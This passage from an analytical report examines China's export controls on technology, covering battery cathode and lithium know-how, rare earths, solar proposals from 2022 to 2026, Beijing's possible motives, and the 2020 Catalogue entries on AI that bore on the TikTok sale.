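The July rule did not apply to batteries or cathode powder. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) addressed these on 9 October 2025, in the same package as its wider rare-earth controls. Its Announcement No. 58 placed several battery products under dual-use export controls, including rechargeable lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, graphite materials for anodes (negative electrodes), and the machines that make cells and cathode powder. The announcement also covered some know-how, including how to make the listed batteries.

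For LFP powder, the limits were a density of 2.5 g/cc and a capacity of 156 mAh/g, both lower than in the Catalogue. According to Project Blue's *China tightens export controls on battery materials and core equipment* (2025), the density limit covered nearly all mid- to high-performance LFP. Announcement No. 58 gives no test pressure, so its density limit is not strictly comparable with the Catalogue's. But a powder with a density of 2.52 g/cc and a capacity of 158 mAh/g could have needed an export licence even though the recipe for making it did not. Exporters of goods just below the limits would have had to declare the exact figures, and customs could have held any shipment it doubted.

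None of this took effect, because MOFCOM's suspension of the October package until 10 January 2027 also covers Announcement No. 58, as 金融界's *11月12日锂电行业信息汇总* (2026) confirms. The ministry has also suspended its ban on selling gallium to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). These suspensions do not affect the Catalogue entries. As of early December 2026, an American company can buy Chinese gallium and high-density LFP powder, but a Chinese company needs a licence to teach it how to make either.

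China exported 7,625 tonnes of LFP powder in May 2026, about eight times as much as a year earlier, according to *China's May LFP Exports Hit New High, Export Landscape Shifts Notably* (2026) by the price data firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). The United States bought the most, roughly 40% of the total. The restriction on know-how has therefore not kept the powder from foreign battery makers. It may even have helped Chinese exporters, since customers without the know-how have to keep buying the powder, but SMM attributes the growth to strong demand abroad.

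### The effect on plants and partners

The clearest reaction came in January 2025, while the rule was still a draft. The Chinese company Jiangsu Jiuwu Hi-Tech told customers that it would stop exporting a lithium sorbent from 1 February, according to documents that Reuters saw. The draft covered the technology for making sorbents, not sales of the finished material, so Jiuwu appears to have gone further than the text required.

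A China-based lawyer told Reuters that MOFCOM officials had visited several firms to discuss the draft and had warned one against a $1 billion export deal. The lawyer also said banks were asking for extra approvals before financing exports of listed items. This account comes from one anonymous source, and MOFCOM did not comment. Still, it fits Jiuwu's decision, and together they suggest that a published draft can hold back exports for months before it has any legal force.

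American lithium projects were among those at risk. Exxon Mobil had studied using Chinese processing equipment in Arkansas, and Koch Industries had agreed in 2023 to use sorbents from a company in Xi'an at its North American operations. Reuters described a possible disruption to such plans but did not report that any project had lost its supply. Vulcan Energy Resources, which has developed its own sorbent for use in Germany, said large lithium companies from North and South America were asking to buy or license it. If those enquiries led to contracts, the draft helped a competitor of the Chinese firms it was meant to protect.

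JETRO noted that no figures had been published, so outsiders cannot count the licences MOFCOM has granted or refused since July 2025. In *MofCom restricts battery cathode, gallium extraction tech exports* (2025), the research firm Trivium China expected officials to let Chinese companies use the technology in their own plants abroad but not license it to foreign competitors.

Lopal's plant in Indonesia is a partial test of the first half of that forecast. It began production in 2024 and could make fourth-generation LFP before the rule, according to SMM's *Changzhou Liyuan's Indonesia Project Phase II Commences*. South Korea's LG Energy Solution had agreed to buy 260,000 tonnes of cathode material from Lopal, and a Ford subsidiary had also signed a supply contract.

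LG also bought a 20% stake in an Indonesian subsidiary of Lopal for about $16 million. Company filings show that Lopal's board approved the sale in February 2025 and that the deal had closed by 11 August, less than four weeks after the rule took effect. A foreign battery maker could evidently still invest in a Chinese-controlled plant. But a minority stake does not give LG the recipe, and Lopal would not have needed a licence if the plant received its technology before July, which it may have.

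In June 2026, Lopal announced another 120,000 tonnes of capacity in Indonesia for second- and third-generation LFP. Yicai's *China's Lopal Plans USD160 Million Indonesia Expansion* (2026) doesn't explain why Lopal chose those generations. The choice is consistent with wanting to avoid applying for a licence, but customers may have preferred cheaper grades.

There is less evidence on licensing to foreign companies. In the best-known case, Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that India's Reliance Industries had paused its plans to make battery cells after the Chinese firm Hithium withdrew from talks on licensing its cell technology. Shah, in *Reliance Industries pauses battery cell plans in India, Bloomberg News reports*, notes that Bloomberg linked the withdrawal to China's curbs on technology transfer and that Reuters could not verify the account. The Catalogue entry covers cathode materials,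 not whole cells. If the report is right, Hithium either withheld more technology than the entry required or was responding to other pressure from Beijing.

The effect on Europe is so far only a prediction. The EU has been offering subsidies to Chinese battery makers that build factories with local partners and share their know-how. MERICS expected the July rule to limit what those companies could share, but it did not identify a deal that the rule had stopped. It also thought Beijing might accept some technology transfer in exchange for access to a rich market.

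South Korean companies have started to make LFP cathodes at home. L&F's subsidiary shipped trial samples from the country's first mass-production line in the summer of 2026 (Tsai, *L&F Plus ships trial samples from South Korea's first LFP cathode line*, 2026). Posco Future M has signed a contract worth about $4.5 billion to supply Samsung SDI from 2027 to 2032. Ahn, in *US rules give Korean LFP makers rare opening against China* (2026), attributes this shift mainly to American tax rules that penalise Chinese battery materials, along with growing demand for energy storage, rather than to China's restrictions.

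Posco also has a Chinese partner, CNGR, which makes cathode raw materials. The two companies are building a dedicated LFP cathode plant in Pohang and aim to start production in 2027. If CNGR brings a process on China's restricted list, it will need a licence from MOFCOM. The decision would show whether the ministry lets a Chinese company share restricted know-how with a foreign competitor.

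## Which technologies did Beijing release, spare or drop from its drafts?

The rare-earth and battery controls alone cannot show that Beijing restricts a technology once China leads in it, because they leave out the leading technologies that Chinese companies stayed free to export. Solar power is the most useful example. The ministries proposed export controls on it in 2022, dropped them in 2023 and proposed new ones in 2026, while China's share of the industry hardly changed.

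### The wafer proposal of 2022

Solar panels begin as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers melt it, grow it into ingots and saw the ingots into thin wafers. They turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels, or modules. Chinese companies spent a decade learning to make wafers larger and thinner, which played a big part in cutting the cost of solar power by more than 90%, according to Energy Connects' *China Mulls Protecting Solar Tech Dominance With Export Ban* (2023).

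On 30 December 2022, the ministries published a draft revision of the Catalogue that included this know-how. The South China Morning Post reported that the draft covered methods for making large wafers, black silicon (treated to reflect very little light) and certain types of crystalline silicon. The draft placed wafer technology in the restricted class, as Chinascope's *China to Limit the Export of Solar Technology; Experts Express Concern* confirms, although many news reports described the proposal as a ban.

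China made 97% of the world's solar wafers, according to The Star's *China mulls protecting solar tech dominance with export ban* (2023), and The China Project's *China drafts new export controls to shore up solar dominance* (2023) put its share of manufacturing in critical solar technologies at about 95%. Analysts at Daiwa Capital Markets thought it reasonable for China to consider a ban, given this dominance and the relatively high barriers to entering the wafer business. Several China experts consulted for Table.Media's *China hinders Western solar expansion* (2023) were all certain that the restrictions would come. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, said that China rarely reverses major regulatory changes after a consultation.

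The experts were wrong, as the final text of December 2023 omitted both large wafers and black silicon, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. CSET's translation of that text has no entry for making solar wafers. Other proposals were also missing from the final text. The draft contained seven additions, according to KPMG (2024), and the final version only four. The number of modified entries rose from 36 to 37, so the ministries may have merged one of the missing additions into an existing entry.

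MOFCOM does not appear to have explained the omission. The fullest public argument against the proposal came from Bai Chong'en, dean of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management and a member of China's top political advisory body. In March 2023 he argued that:

- wafer making was not especially difficult, and China led because of its mature supply chain and low labour costs
- the United States, Europe, Japan and Taiwan already made purer wafers for computer chips, so they could also make solar ones
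- Western companies were already restarting production of wafer-slicing equipment
- slow approvals could cost Chinese companies their best chance to expand abroad.

Analysts raised a similar worry about plants that Chinese manufacturers wanted to build in Southeast Asia. These objections are consistent with the ministries' decision, but no public evidence shows that they caused it. Officials may also have meant only to postpone the controls.

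If Bai's first point was right, China had nearly the whole market without having know-how that foreigners lacked, and a restriction would have achieved little. Daiwa's view of the barriers to entry suggests otherwise.

### Solar returns in 2026

The draft of 16 October 2026 lists 12 solar technologies, going well beyond wafers. It would ban exports of some and require licences for others. The table combines descriptions from China's Ministry of Commerce, AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

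| Step | Proposed for a ban | Proposed for licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Large-scale fluidised-bed production | Technology for lines making at least 30,000 tonnes a year |
| Wafers | Some thin wafers | Some wafers that meet set thresholds |
| Cells and modules | Perovskite and tandem designs | Advanced silicon cells, including TOPCon, heterojunction and XBC designs |

Fluidised-bed production of polysilicon costs less and uses less energy than the Siemens process, which most plants use. Perovskites are crystals that could convert more sunlight into electricity than silicon does. A tandem cell has a layer of perovskite and a layer of silicon, so it captures more of the spectrum.

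The polysilicon threshold matches the best Chinese plants. Chinese companies imported an improved Siemens process about 20 years ago and raised the capacity of a single line from thousands of tonnes a year to about 30,000, according to an industry expert in 东方财富网's *中国拟对12项光伏技术出口管制* (2026), a repost from the news site The Paper. A company could still export the technology for a 20,000-tonne Siemens line without a licence if the technology met none of the other thresholds.

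The draft requires a licence to export a process for making p-type heterojunction cells if the best cells convert either at least 23% of sunlight under a standard test for use on the ground or at least 20.5% under a test that simulates sunlight in space. The Paper interprets the space test as a sign that officials have satellites in mind, since engineers regard p-type heterojunction and perovskite tandem cells as leading candidates for powering them.

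Unlike the older entries on know-how, the solar proposal in the official notice, 商务部 (2026), also covers key equipment that embodies the listed technology. China's Ministry of Commerce said this meant only a small number of machines, and only those whose technology met the thresholds. It also said that companies often export know-how when they sell, install, adjust or upgrade a production line, and would need a technology licence for this work. Finished solar products would remain free to export.

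China's market share does not explain why the ministries dropped wafers in 2023 and returned to them in 2026.

| Date | China's position | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | About 97% of wafer output | Licensing proposed for wafer technology |
| December 2023 | 97% of wafer output at the start of the year | Wafer technology left out |
| October 2026 | 96.4% of wafer capacity in 2025 | Bans and licensing proposed for 12 technologies |

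The last figure measures capacity instead of output, so the small fall may only reflect the change in measure. For the other steps, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association put China's share of world capacity in 2025 at 95.3% for polysilicon, 90.3% for cells and 76.2% for modules.

Conditions in the industry did change. The association said that overcapacity and price competition had hurt Chinese companies while foreign governments protected their own manufacturers. Some countries also required foreign investors to share core processes and barred them from controlling the plants. The Paper's article describes Chinese companies selling foreigners complete factories, including equipment, processes and staff training. A company short of orders at home has good reason to make such a sale, even if the buyer later competes with the whole Chinese industry.

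United Solar's polysilicon plant in Oman, one of these factories, suggests that such fears can be exaggerated. The plant, which has a capacity of 100,000 tonnes a year, opened in February 2026 with Chinese equipment, engineering and management, but has since stopped production because its costs were too high to compete. This supports Bai's view that China's advantage depends heavily on things Beijing cannot withhold by refusing an export licence, such as cheap inputs and nearby suppliers. However, this is only one plant, and it opened during a glut.

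The association expects officials to approve normal applications, though outsiders cannot check this. Tan Youru, a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, expects foreign manufacturers to keep access to equipment that is slightly below China's best but can still be competitive internationally. If so, the draft would slow the spread of the newest methods without stopping other countries from building solar factories.

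Beijing's biomedicine proposals would ban companies from selling ownership of their own process platforms for cell and gene therapies, but not from licensing those platforms abroad or using them to make drugs for foreign clients. The AI proposals also contain exemptions, including one for technology already in the public domain.

### What the ministries deleted

MOFCOM says that its revisions since 2001 have released technologies as well as added them, and that it adjusts the list as technology develops. The 2023 and 2025 revisions support the first claim. The ministries deleted 34 entries and added four in 2023, then deleted three and added one in 2025.

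The known examples are mostly minor. In 2023 the ministries lifted a ban on exporting technology for making plant growth regulators, according to Covington. They also removed restrictions on exporting technology for making medical diagnostic devices and for extracting and recognising the features of a target. The target-recognition technology could have military uses, so it may still be subject to dual-use export controls despite its removal from the Catalogue.

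Two of the three deletions in 2025 covered traditional Chinese building technology, which the ministries had listed as both prohibited and restricted. The third removed a restriction on technology for controlling the environment inside buildings. None of these technologies gave China a commercially important lead, so the deletions look more like tidying up than a decision to share valuable know-how.

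The tidying is also incomplete. CSET's translation of the July 2025 text still includes:

- supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second, a speed that a single AI chip can now exceed in low-precision arithmetic
- Chinese character processing for videotex, a way of sending pages of text to home screens that was popular in the 1980s
- security technology defined by a 2006 standard for operating systems, which the authorities replaced in 2020
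- touch-sensitive equipment for timing swimming races.

MOFCOM's account is therefore only partly right. The ministry does release old technology, but it can leave an obsolete entry in place for many years. The Catalogue is also a poor guide to where China leads today, because an entry may reflect a lead, a military concern or a 2008 decision that nobody has revisited.

### Leading industries with few controls

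Success in an industry has not been enough to give it a prominent place in the Catalogue. China is the world's largest maker of electric cars and ships, has the longest high-speed rail network and is home to Huawei, one of the biggest suppliers of telecoms equipment. Yet the July 2025 text covers these four industries only in part, and the October 2026 draft adds no section on any of them.

| Industry | Related technology in the Catalogue | No specific entry for |
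|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Advanced LFP cathode materials; high-performance lidar (laser sensing) | Complete cars, drive motors or battery packs |
| High-speed rail | Active noise control for trains | Trains, track or signalling |
| Telecoms equipment | Encryption, some antennas and optical fibre, older mobile signal processing | 5G base stations or networks |
| Shipbuilding | Shallow-draught hulls, hovercraft skirts, pump jets, some propeller work | Container ships or gas carriers |

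The gaps are only partial. An electric car may contain a magnet or cathode material whose recipe China controls, even though no entry covers the car itself. One broad entry on heavy machinery mentions maritime equipment, so officials could perhaps apply it to some shipbuilding technology. The Catalogue also covers container cranes and other port machinery. Still, a Chinese carmaker building a factory abroad faces far fewer written controls than a company that wants to build a rare-earth refinery there.

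Some of these industries are weaker evidence than others against the claim about China's lead. A country can sell more than anyone else without having technology that others lack. Siemens, Alstom and Japanese manufacturers build high-speed trains, Ericsson and Nokia make 5G networks, and South Korean shipyards build advanced gas carriers, so buyers could get the know-how elsewhere if China banned its export. Electric cars are a harder case, because Chinese companies have a large cost advantage that many foreign carmakers have struggled to match. But part of that advantage comes from batteries, where the ministries did impose controls, and they may have decided that protecting the most valuable component was enough.

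### Guidance before a formal rule

Companies may not be free to take a technology abroad even if the Catalogue omits it. Officials can also speak to them privately, as they did in the solar industry months before publishing a draft.

In early April 2026, some provincial planning agencies summoned local makers of solar equipment, asked about their exports and gave them guidance, according to trade press reports cited by 东方财富网. MOFCOM then consulted manufacturers about adding solar equipment to its export controls, Reuters reported that month. Reuters said curbs could threaten plans by Tesla and other American companies to expand production in the United States. By May, some accounts described a narrower focus for the expected rules. *How China’s HJT curb accelerates domestic consolidation and redefines solar competition* (Huang, 2026) described reported plans to control heterojunction equipment.

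It is unclear how binding the early guidance was. An industry analyst told The Paper at the time that there was no explicit restriction. The analyst also mentioned rumours that American buyers were behind some of India's equipment purchases, which would give officials a reason to watch sales to third countries. Reuters had reported that Beijing was curbing exports of solar manufacturing technology to India. The Catalogue had no solar entry during these discussions, so a company that checked only the published list would have missed the pressure.

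The same could be true of electric cars or high-speed trains. Private advice leaves little public record, and a company that abandons a foreign plant may never say whether officials asked it to. The industries in the table may therefore still face political controls, even though most Catalogue controls don't apply to them.

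## Why does Beijing restrict a technology when it does?

China's share of the solar wafer industry was about the same in 2023, when its ministries dropped the wafer controls, as in 2026, when they proposed new ones, so something besides market share must affect their decisions. Officials, scholars and foreign analysts offer four main explanations: China wants to protect a lead, to gain leverage over other countries, to prevent dangerous uses, or to keep factories and jobs at home. All four can be true at once, but they predict different dates, legal forms and targets for the restrictions.

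### Four explanations and what they predict

After the rare-earth revision of December 2023, the state newspaper Global Times argued in *No need to overreact to China's ban on rare-earth technology exports* (2023) that China had spent decades and a great deal of money acquiring its processing methods and could reasonably stop them from leaking to competitors. If Beijing's motive is to protect a lead, the ministries can be expected to act soon after Chinese companies pull ahead, or when foreign competitors start asking for the know-how. They would restrict know-how and not products, because companies profit from a lead by selling products. They would also set their thresholds at the newest methods and treat all foreign countries alike. They would ban the export of know-how that China never wants to share and require a licence for know-how that it might share for a good price.

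Beijing may also restrict exports to gain leverage. Triolo describes China's mineral controls as a response to American chip controls, with each side now able to hurt the other through export licensing. If leverage is the motive, we should expect controls to follow a foreign measure within days or weeks. They should fall on goods, because a shortage of magnets hurts a factory at once, while losing access to a production method may not hurt it for years. Licences should be more useful than bans, since officials can slow or speed up approvals as talks proceed. The controls should target the country responsible, or the materials it needs most, and Beijing should relax them in return for concessions.

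MOFCOM says its dual-use controls are meant to prevent dangerous uses. In October 2025, it said that medium and heavy rare earths had important military uses and that, at a time of frequent conflicts, China was acting to defend peace and meet its non-proliferation obligations. It stressed that the controls were not bans and that compliant applications for civilian use would be approved. If this explanation is right, we would expect Beijing to impose controls in response to wars or new military uses, not tariffs. We would also expect officials to check the end user, refuse military buyers of any nationality, and keep the controls for as long as the danger lasts.

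Fewer official statements support the jobs explanation. Song and Wu (2025), of Renmin University in Beijing, argue that leading countries in general obstruct the spread of technology because they fear for their security and industrial advantage. Losing that advantage can bring domestic political pressure and strain public finances. We would expect a government with this motive to act when companies start moving plants abroad or when factories at home run short of orders. It would control equipment and investment as well as production methods, even where a Chinese company owns the foreign plant. It would worry most about the countries that attract factories.

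In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce temporarily banned helium exports to secure domestic supply, although China is a major importer of the gas (MOFCOM, 2026). Helium is a good, not a technology, but the ban shows that Beijing will restrict exports for the sake of its own manufacturers even where it has no lead.

### The official reasons

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has explained recent revisions of the Catalogue in very similar words. In December 2023 it cited technological change and the need to safeguard economic security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). The law firm Han Kun noted that an official called the revision routine. In July 2025 the ministry gave much the same reasons and did not mention a Chinese technological lead. Global Times reported that the ministry described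 the October 2026 draft as a regular part of managing the technology trade and said it did not target any country.

The dual-use announcements have their own standard wording. For example, China's Ministry of Commerce cited national security and non-proliferation to justify the battery controls of October 2025. The wording differs from that used for the Catalogue because the two systems have separate legal bases. According to CISTEC, China created the Catalogue when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, to list exceptions to its new openness. The Catalogue originally covered technology without security uses, and the 2020 revision added high technology that also affects security.

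Beijing's stated reasons for restricting battery materials reveal little about its motives. In July 2025 the ministries restricted the recipe for dense LFP powder, a car-battery material, mainly on grounds of economic security, though they also mentioned "sensitive sectors" without explanation. Twelve weeks later MOFCOM announced controls on the powder, citing non-proliferation. The powder's military importance is unlikely to have changed so much in that time.

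The October 2026 draft mixes the two kinds of reason. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports national security concerns about the "misuse and abuse" of technology, which is closer to the language of the dual-use regime. Officials sometimes acknowledge retaliation more openly. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) said it had put ten American entities on an export control list partly in response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". MOFCOM has not given retaliation as a reason for any Catalogue entry.

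### Xi on foreign dependence

Xi Jinping made the best-known argument for leverage in a speech to the Communist Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission on 10 April 2020. He called on China to extend its lead in strong industries and develop some "assassin's mace" technologies, a Chinese expression for a decisive hidden weapon. He also called for making international supply chains more dependent on China, according to *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, a literal translation by the American think tank CSIS. The official English version, Xi (2021), is milder, referring to technologies that bring a decisive advantage and to China's deeper "involvement" in global supply chains.

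In both the Chinese text of Xi's speech and the official English version, the deterrent is against foreigners who cut off supplies to China. The CSIS translation misleadingly describes a deterrent based on cutting off supplies to foreigners. Xi was therefore describing an ability to retaliate, not a plan to withhold exports first, and in the same speech he opposed turning supply chains into weapons. He also said that China must not neglect manufacturing, which can support the jobs explanation.

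Xi named four fields in which China should strengthen its advantage: high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. His speech is an unreliable guide to the Catalogue, because the ministries have restricted battery know-how and proposed controls on solar but left complete trains and 5G networks largely alone. One possible reason is that selling more trains and networks abroad makes other countries more dependent on China, and controls could reduce those sales.

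Restricting the technology for making a product while still selling the product, as China does with LFP powder, avoids that problem and keeps customers dependent. Protecting a lead can therefore build leverage for later. The two explanations still differ on what triggers a control and whether Beijing would give it up in a trade deal.

### Cui Fan on the October 2025 measures

Cui Fan, a professor at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics who also advises MOFCOM, made the most detailed Chinese case for the rare-earth controls of October 2025. His essay, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, sets them at the end of a long exchange. The main steps in 2025 were:

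- 2–4 April: the United States announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced an equal tariff and began licensing seven rare earths.
- 12–13 May: the two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva. The next day Washington issued guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world.
- Late May: Washington restricted ethane, chip design software and supplies for China's state aircraft maker. Foreign media linked these steps to China's slow approval of rare-earth exports.
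- 9–10 June: in London, China agreed to approve qualified licence applications, and the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions.
- 12–16 September: the United States added 34 Chinese entities to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.
- 29 September: Washington extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.
- 9 October: China announced its rare-earth and battery controls, including a 50% ownership rule of its own.

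Cui argues that the October package was reciprocal, not an escalation. The American ownership rule reached the affiliates of more than 1,100 listed entities in mainland China, while the Chinese version affected those of a few dozen American ones. China's dual-use list had about 900 items and the American one more than 3,000. A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, replied that an equivalent American step would require a licence for every sale worldwide of a chip made with American technology. Cui counts the companies and items on the lists, whereas the critic considers how much of world trade would have needed permission. By the critic's measure, the Chinese rule was unusually broad.

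A senior American official complained that Beijing could not have written such complex rules in two weeks. Cui largely agrees. He traces the legal preparation to a Communist Party decision of October 2019, followed by the Export Control Law in 2020 and detailed regulations in December 2024. Triolo says preparation of the licensing regime began in 2022, the year of the first broad American chip controls. On either account, preparation began years before the American ownership rule, so that rule can explain only the timing of MOFCOM's action on 9 October.

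The London talks also gave Beijing a reason to use such controls again. Washington had always insisted that its own export controls were purely a security matter and not open to negotiation. Cui believes the talks were probably the first time Washington responded to Chinese concerns about them. The terms of the exchange suggest that rare earths helped bring about this change, though Cui did not say that they forced it.

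### A method for choosing technologies

Chen Zhe and colleagues (2023), of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, recommended that China concentrate its export controls on "key core technologies". They also proposed licensing exceptions, a selection process involving several ministries, and regular updates. They drew on American law but also wanted to link the controls more closely to China's rules on foreign investment and sanctions, so that their proposal would serve to retaliate as well as to protect technology.

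A paper of March 2026 in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further and proposes a procedure. Researchers first collect candidates from existing technology lists and patent data, then have experts screen them and add others, and finally grade the results. For advanced materials alone they analysed more than 215,000 international patent records, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies*. A technology has to pass three tests, which Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026) sets out:

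- Necessity: the technology is strategically important, and China really leads the world in it.
- Feasibility: the technology is mature enough to control, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- Impact: the restriction would not cost China more than its rivals in innovation, jobs or trade.

This procedure applies the lead explanation and adds two conditions. It also helps explain cases that a lead alone cannot. High-speed train technology would fail the feasibility test because European and Japanese companies also have it, and solar wafers might have failed it in 2023 if Bai Chong'en was right about foreign chipmakers. The best LFP cathode technology would have a good chance of passing.

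In a trial, the researchers identified 63 technologies in which China led or was competing for the lead, and sorted them into urgent, forward-looking and reserve groups. They lacked the time and data to assess foreign alternatives or the cost of restrictions, so the trial mainly assessed how strong China's position was. Peng Xianke, the first author, told the South China Morning Post that the work was "only an academic-level exploration" and that the government had not adopted it. Trivium China still expects the work to reach senior officials, because it believes such research appears only when leaders want options.

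Perovskite solar cells were among the 63, and seven months later the ministries proposed a ban on exporting perovskite technology. One match from such a long list is weak evidence of influence, because officials and academics could easily have picked the same well-known field independently. The paper also called the management of the Catalogue "weak", and Trivium China describes the system as more reactive than strategic. The method was proposed for future decisions and does not describe earlier ones well.

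### The cases side by side

The table applies the explanations to eight measures. No source gives the date when China took the lead in each technology, so the third column measures the gap from the earliest figure or product that shows a lead, and the true gap may be longer.

| Measure | China's share | Years from lead to restriction | Foreign measure just before | Draft or final | Ban or licence |
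|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth separation know-how, 2008 or earlier | About 90% of mining in 2012 | Unknown | None identified | Final | Ban |
| Solar wafer know-how, December 2022 | 97% of wafers | Unknown | US chip controls, 12 weeks earlier | Draft, later dropped | Licence |
| Rare-earth magnet know-how, December 2023 | 84% of neodymium magnets | Unknown | US listing of 13 Chinese entities, days earlier | Final | Ban |
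| Seven rare earths, April 2025 | About 90% of refining | At least 12, by mining share | US tariffs, two days earlier | Final | Licence |
| LFP cathode know-how, July 2025 | Nearly 90% of supply | About 1, for the newest grade | US chip controls, a month before the draft; none just before the final text | Final | Licence |
| Lithium refining know-how, July 2025 | 60% of capacity | Unknown | Same as for LFP | Final | Licence |
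| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | About 90% of refining | At least 13, by mining share | US ownership rule, ten days earlier | Final, now suspended | Licence |
| Solar know-how and key equipment, October 2026 | 96.4% of wafer capacity | Nearly 4 or more, for wafers | None identified | Draft | Both |

The controls on goods fit the leverage explanation best. Digitimes found that China's 2023 controls followed foreign ones. China restricted gallium and germanium after a Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines, and graphite days after Washington updated its chip controls. In December 2024 MOFCOM went further, naming the United States as its target and in principle ending licences for gallium, germanium and antimony exports there.

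However, timing alone is weaker evidence that Beijing was responding to Washington than it seems. Cui counts around 20 new American measures between the Madrid talks in mid-September 2025 and 9 October, so almost any Chinese announcement in that period would have followed an American one within days. The content of the October package is better evidence, because China copied the ownership rule that Washington had introduced ten days before.

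China's later decisions suggest that the October controls were meant more as leverage than to prevent dangerous use. China suspended them after a truce with Washington and extended the pause during trade talks, even though medium and heavy rare earths still had military uses. A government concerned mainly with weapons would have had little reason to include those controls in a deal. The security motive fits the older measures better, since MOFCOM kept both the April licensing rules and its ban on supplying American military users.

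### The Catalogue cases

The revision of December 2023 fits several explanations. The ministries had been consulting on it since December 2022, so retaliation for the American listing of 13 entities, which came days before the revision, explains at most the date of publication. Global Times denied that the revision was retaliation and noted that China's rare-earth exports had grown by 10% in the first 11 months of 2023. That growth supports the newspaper's account of the Catalogue, since Beijing was selling more of the product while withholding the know-how. But its assurance that China would not disrupt supply chains to hurt others was hard to believe after April 2025.

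The LFP entry is the clearest case of Beijing restricting a technology to protect a lead. The final text appeared on 15 July 2025, five weeks after the London talks and one day after the chip company Nvidia confirmed that Washington was preparing to license sales of its H20 chip to China. That timing makes retaliation an unlikely motive. The ministries also set the threshold at the newest grades, left the powder free to export and named no country. The motive for the January draft is less clear, because it came about a month after new American chip controls. Even if those controls prompted the draft, Beijing completed it after relations had improved.

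The translators at CSET read the July revision as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in battery technology. This is plausible for cathodes but less convincing for lithium refining, where China's lead was smaller. The reasoning also risks being circular, because the listing can't be used both to show that officials believed in a lead and to show that this belief caused the listing. A country may also restrict a technology because it fears losing its lead.

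Solar power is the hardest case to explain by China's lead alone. Han Kun reports that the ministries narrowed the 2023 revision in response to comments from industry, and that solar companies expanding abroad benefited. The narrowing also counts against the jobs explanation, under which officials would have kept the wafer controls to hold production in China.

By 2026 the jobs explanation looked stronger, since the industry had too much capacity and the new draft covered key equipment as well as recipes. But finished panels could still be exported freely, and an unnamed solar executive told Global Times that the aim was to open mature technology while protecting the most advanced. Cui said that updating the Catalogue would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies while restricting its research. Global Times also noted China's global lead in perovskite cells and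 the uses of heterojunction cells in space, which suggests two motives within the draft.

### How well does a lead predict a restriction?

China had the largest share of world output, or a strong position, in nine of the fields compared so far: rare-earth separation, magnets, LFP cathodes, lithium refining, solar wafers, electric cars, high-speed rail, telecoms equipment and ships. By the end of 2025, Chinese ministries had restricted the core know-how in four of them. This is only a rough guide to how often Beijing restricts such technologies. Even if the nine were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 14% to 79%. The sample is not random, since the rare-earth and battery cases attracted attention because Beijing had restricted them. Counting electric cars and their batteries as one industry would also change the result.

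Testing whether a lead predicts restriction would require checking whether the ministries restrict technologies more often when China leads in them. Nobody appears to have made that comparison, and the Catalogue's many old and minor entries would make it difficult.

China's lead in an industry is a better guide to which know-how Beijing might restrict than to when. In the cases with usable dates, the restriction came from about one year to more than a decade after China took the lead. For goods, a new American measure has been a better warning that a restriction is coming. For know-how, the more useful sign may be that foreign companies are about to obtain it, as they were in batteries through licensing talks and joint ventures, and in solar through the sale of whole factories. That pattern is based on two industries, and in one of them the ministries have published only a draft of the restriction.

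## How did China use export law on AI before October 2026?

China used export law on AI in the same way as on batteries and solar power, but years earlier. In August 2020, while American companies were bidding for TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, China's ministries added the technology behind the app to the Catalogue. The listing helped Beijing shape the eventual deal. Export law was much less useful in 2026, when officials wanted to undo Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus and used investment law instead.

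### The entries of August 2020

On 6 August 2020, President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days. The US committee that reviews foreign investment also ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders. On 28 August, the Chinese ministries published a revised Catalogue.

The revision put five AI items in the restricted class. CSET's translation, *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology*, lists them as speech synthesis, interfaces such as speech recognition, software that scores pronunciation, automatic exam grading, and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The last item describes TikTok's best-known feature, an algorithm that uses people's past behaviour to choose their next video.

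Cui Fan, the trade expert who later defended the rare-earth controls, soon told Xinhua that TikTok's foreign business relied on technology in China. Any new owner would probably need code from there, or the right to use it, and might also need Chinese technical services. CGTN's *Planned TikTok deal entails China's approval under revised catalogue* (2020) reports that he advised ByteDance to consider suspending substantive negotiations. Exporters of restricted technology need a letter of intent before such negotiations, so the listing could delay a sale immediately.

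MOFCOM's spokesman said on 3 September that the changes did not target particular companies, according to Fortune's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020). He also told companies with listed technology to consult their provincial commerce department before transferring it abroad. The denial is hard to accept in full because the revision came three weeks after Trump's order. But the revision also changed dozens of entries in fields from farming to radar, and it covered exam grading, which has little to do with TikTok. The ministries had probably been working on the revision for some time and may have added or kept the recommendation item with TikTok's sale in mind.

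They later narrowed the AI items, as Han Kun (2024) and Clifford Chance describe.

| Technology | August 2020 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | Any language | Only technology specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages |
| AI interactive interfaces | Any language | Only technology specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages |
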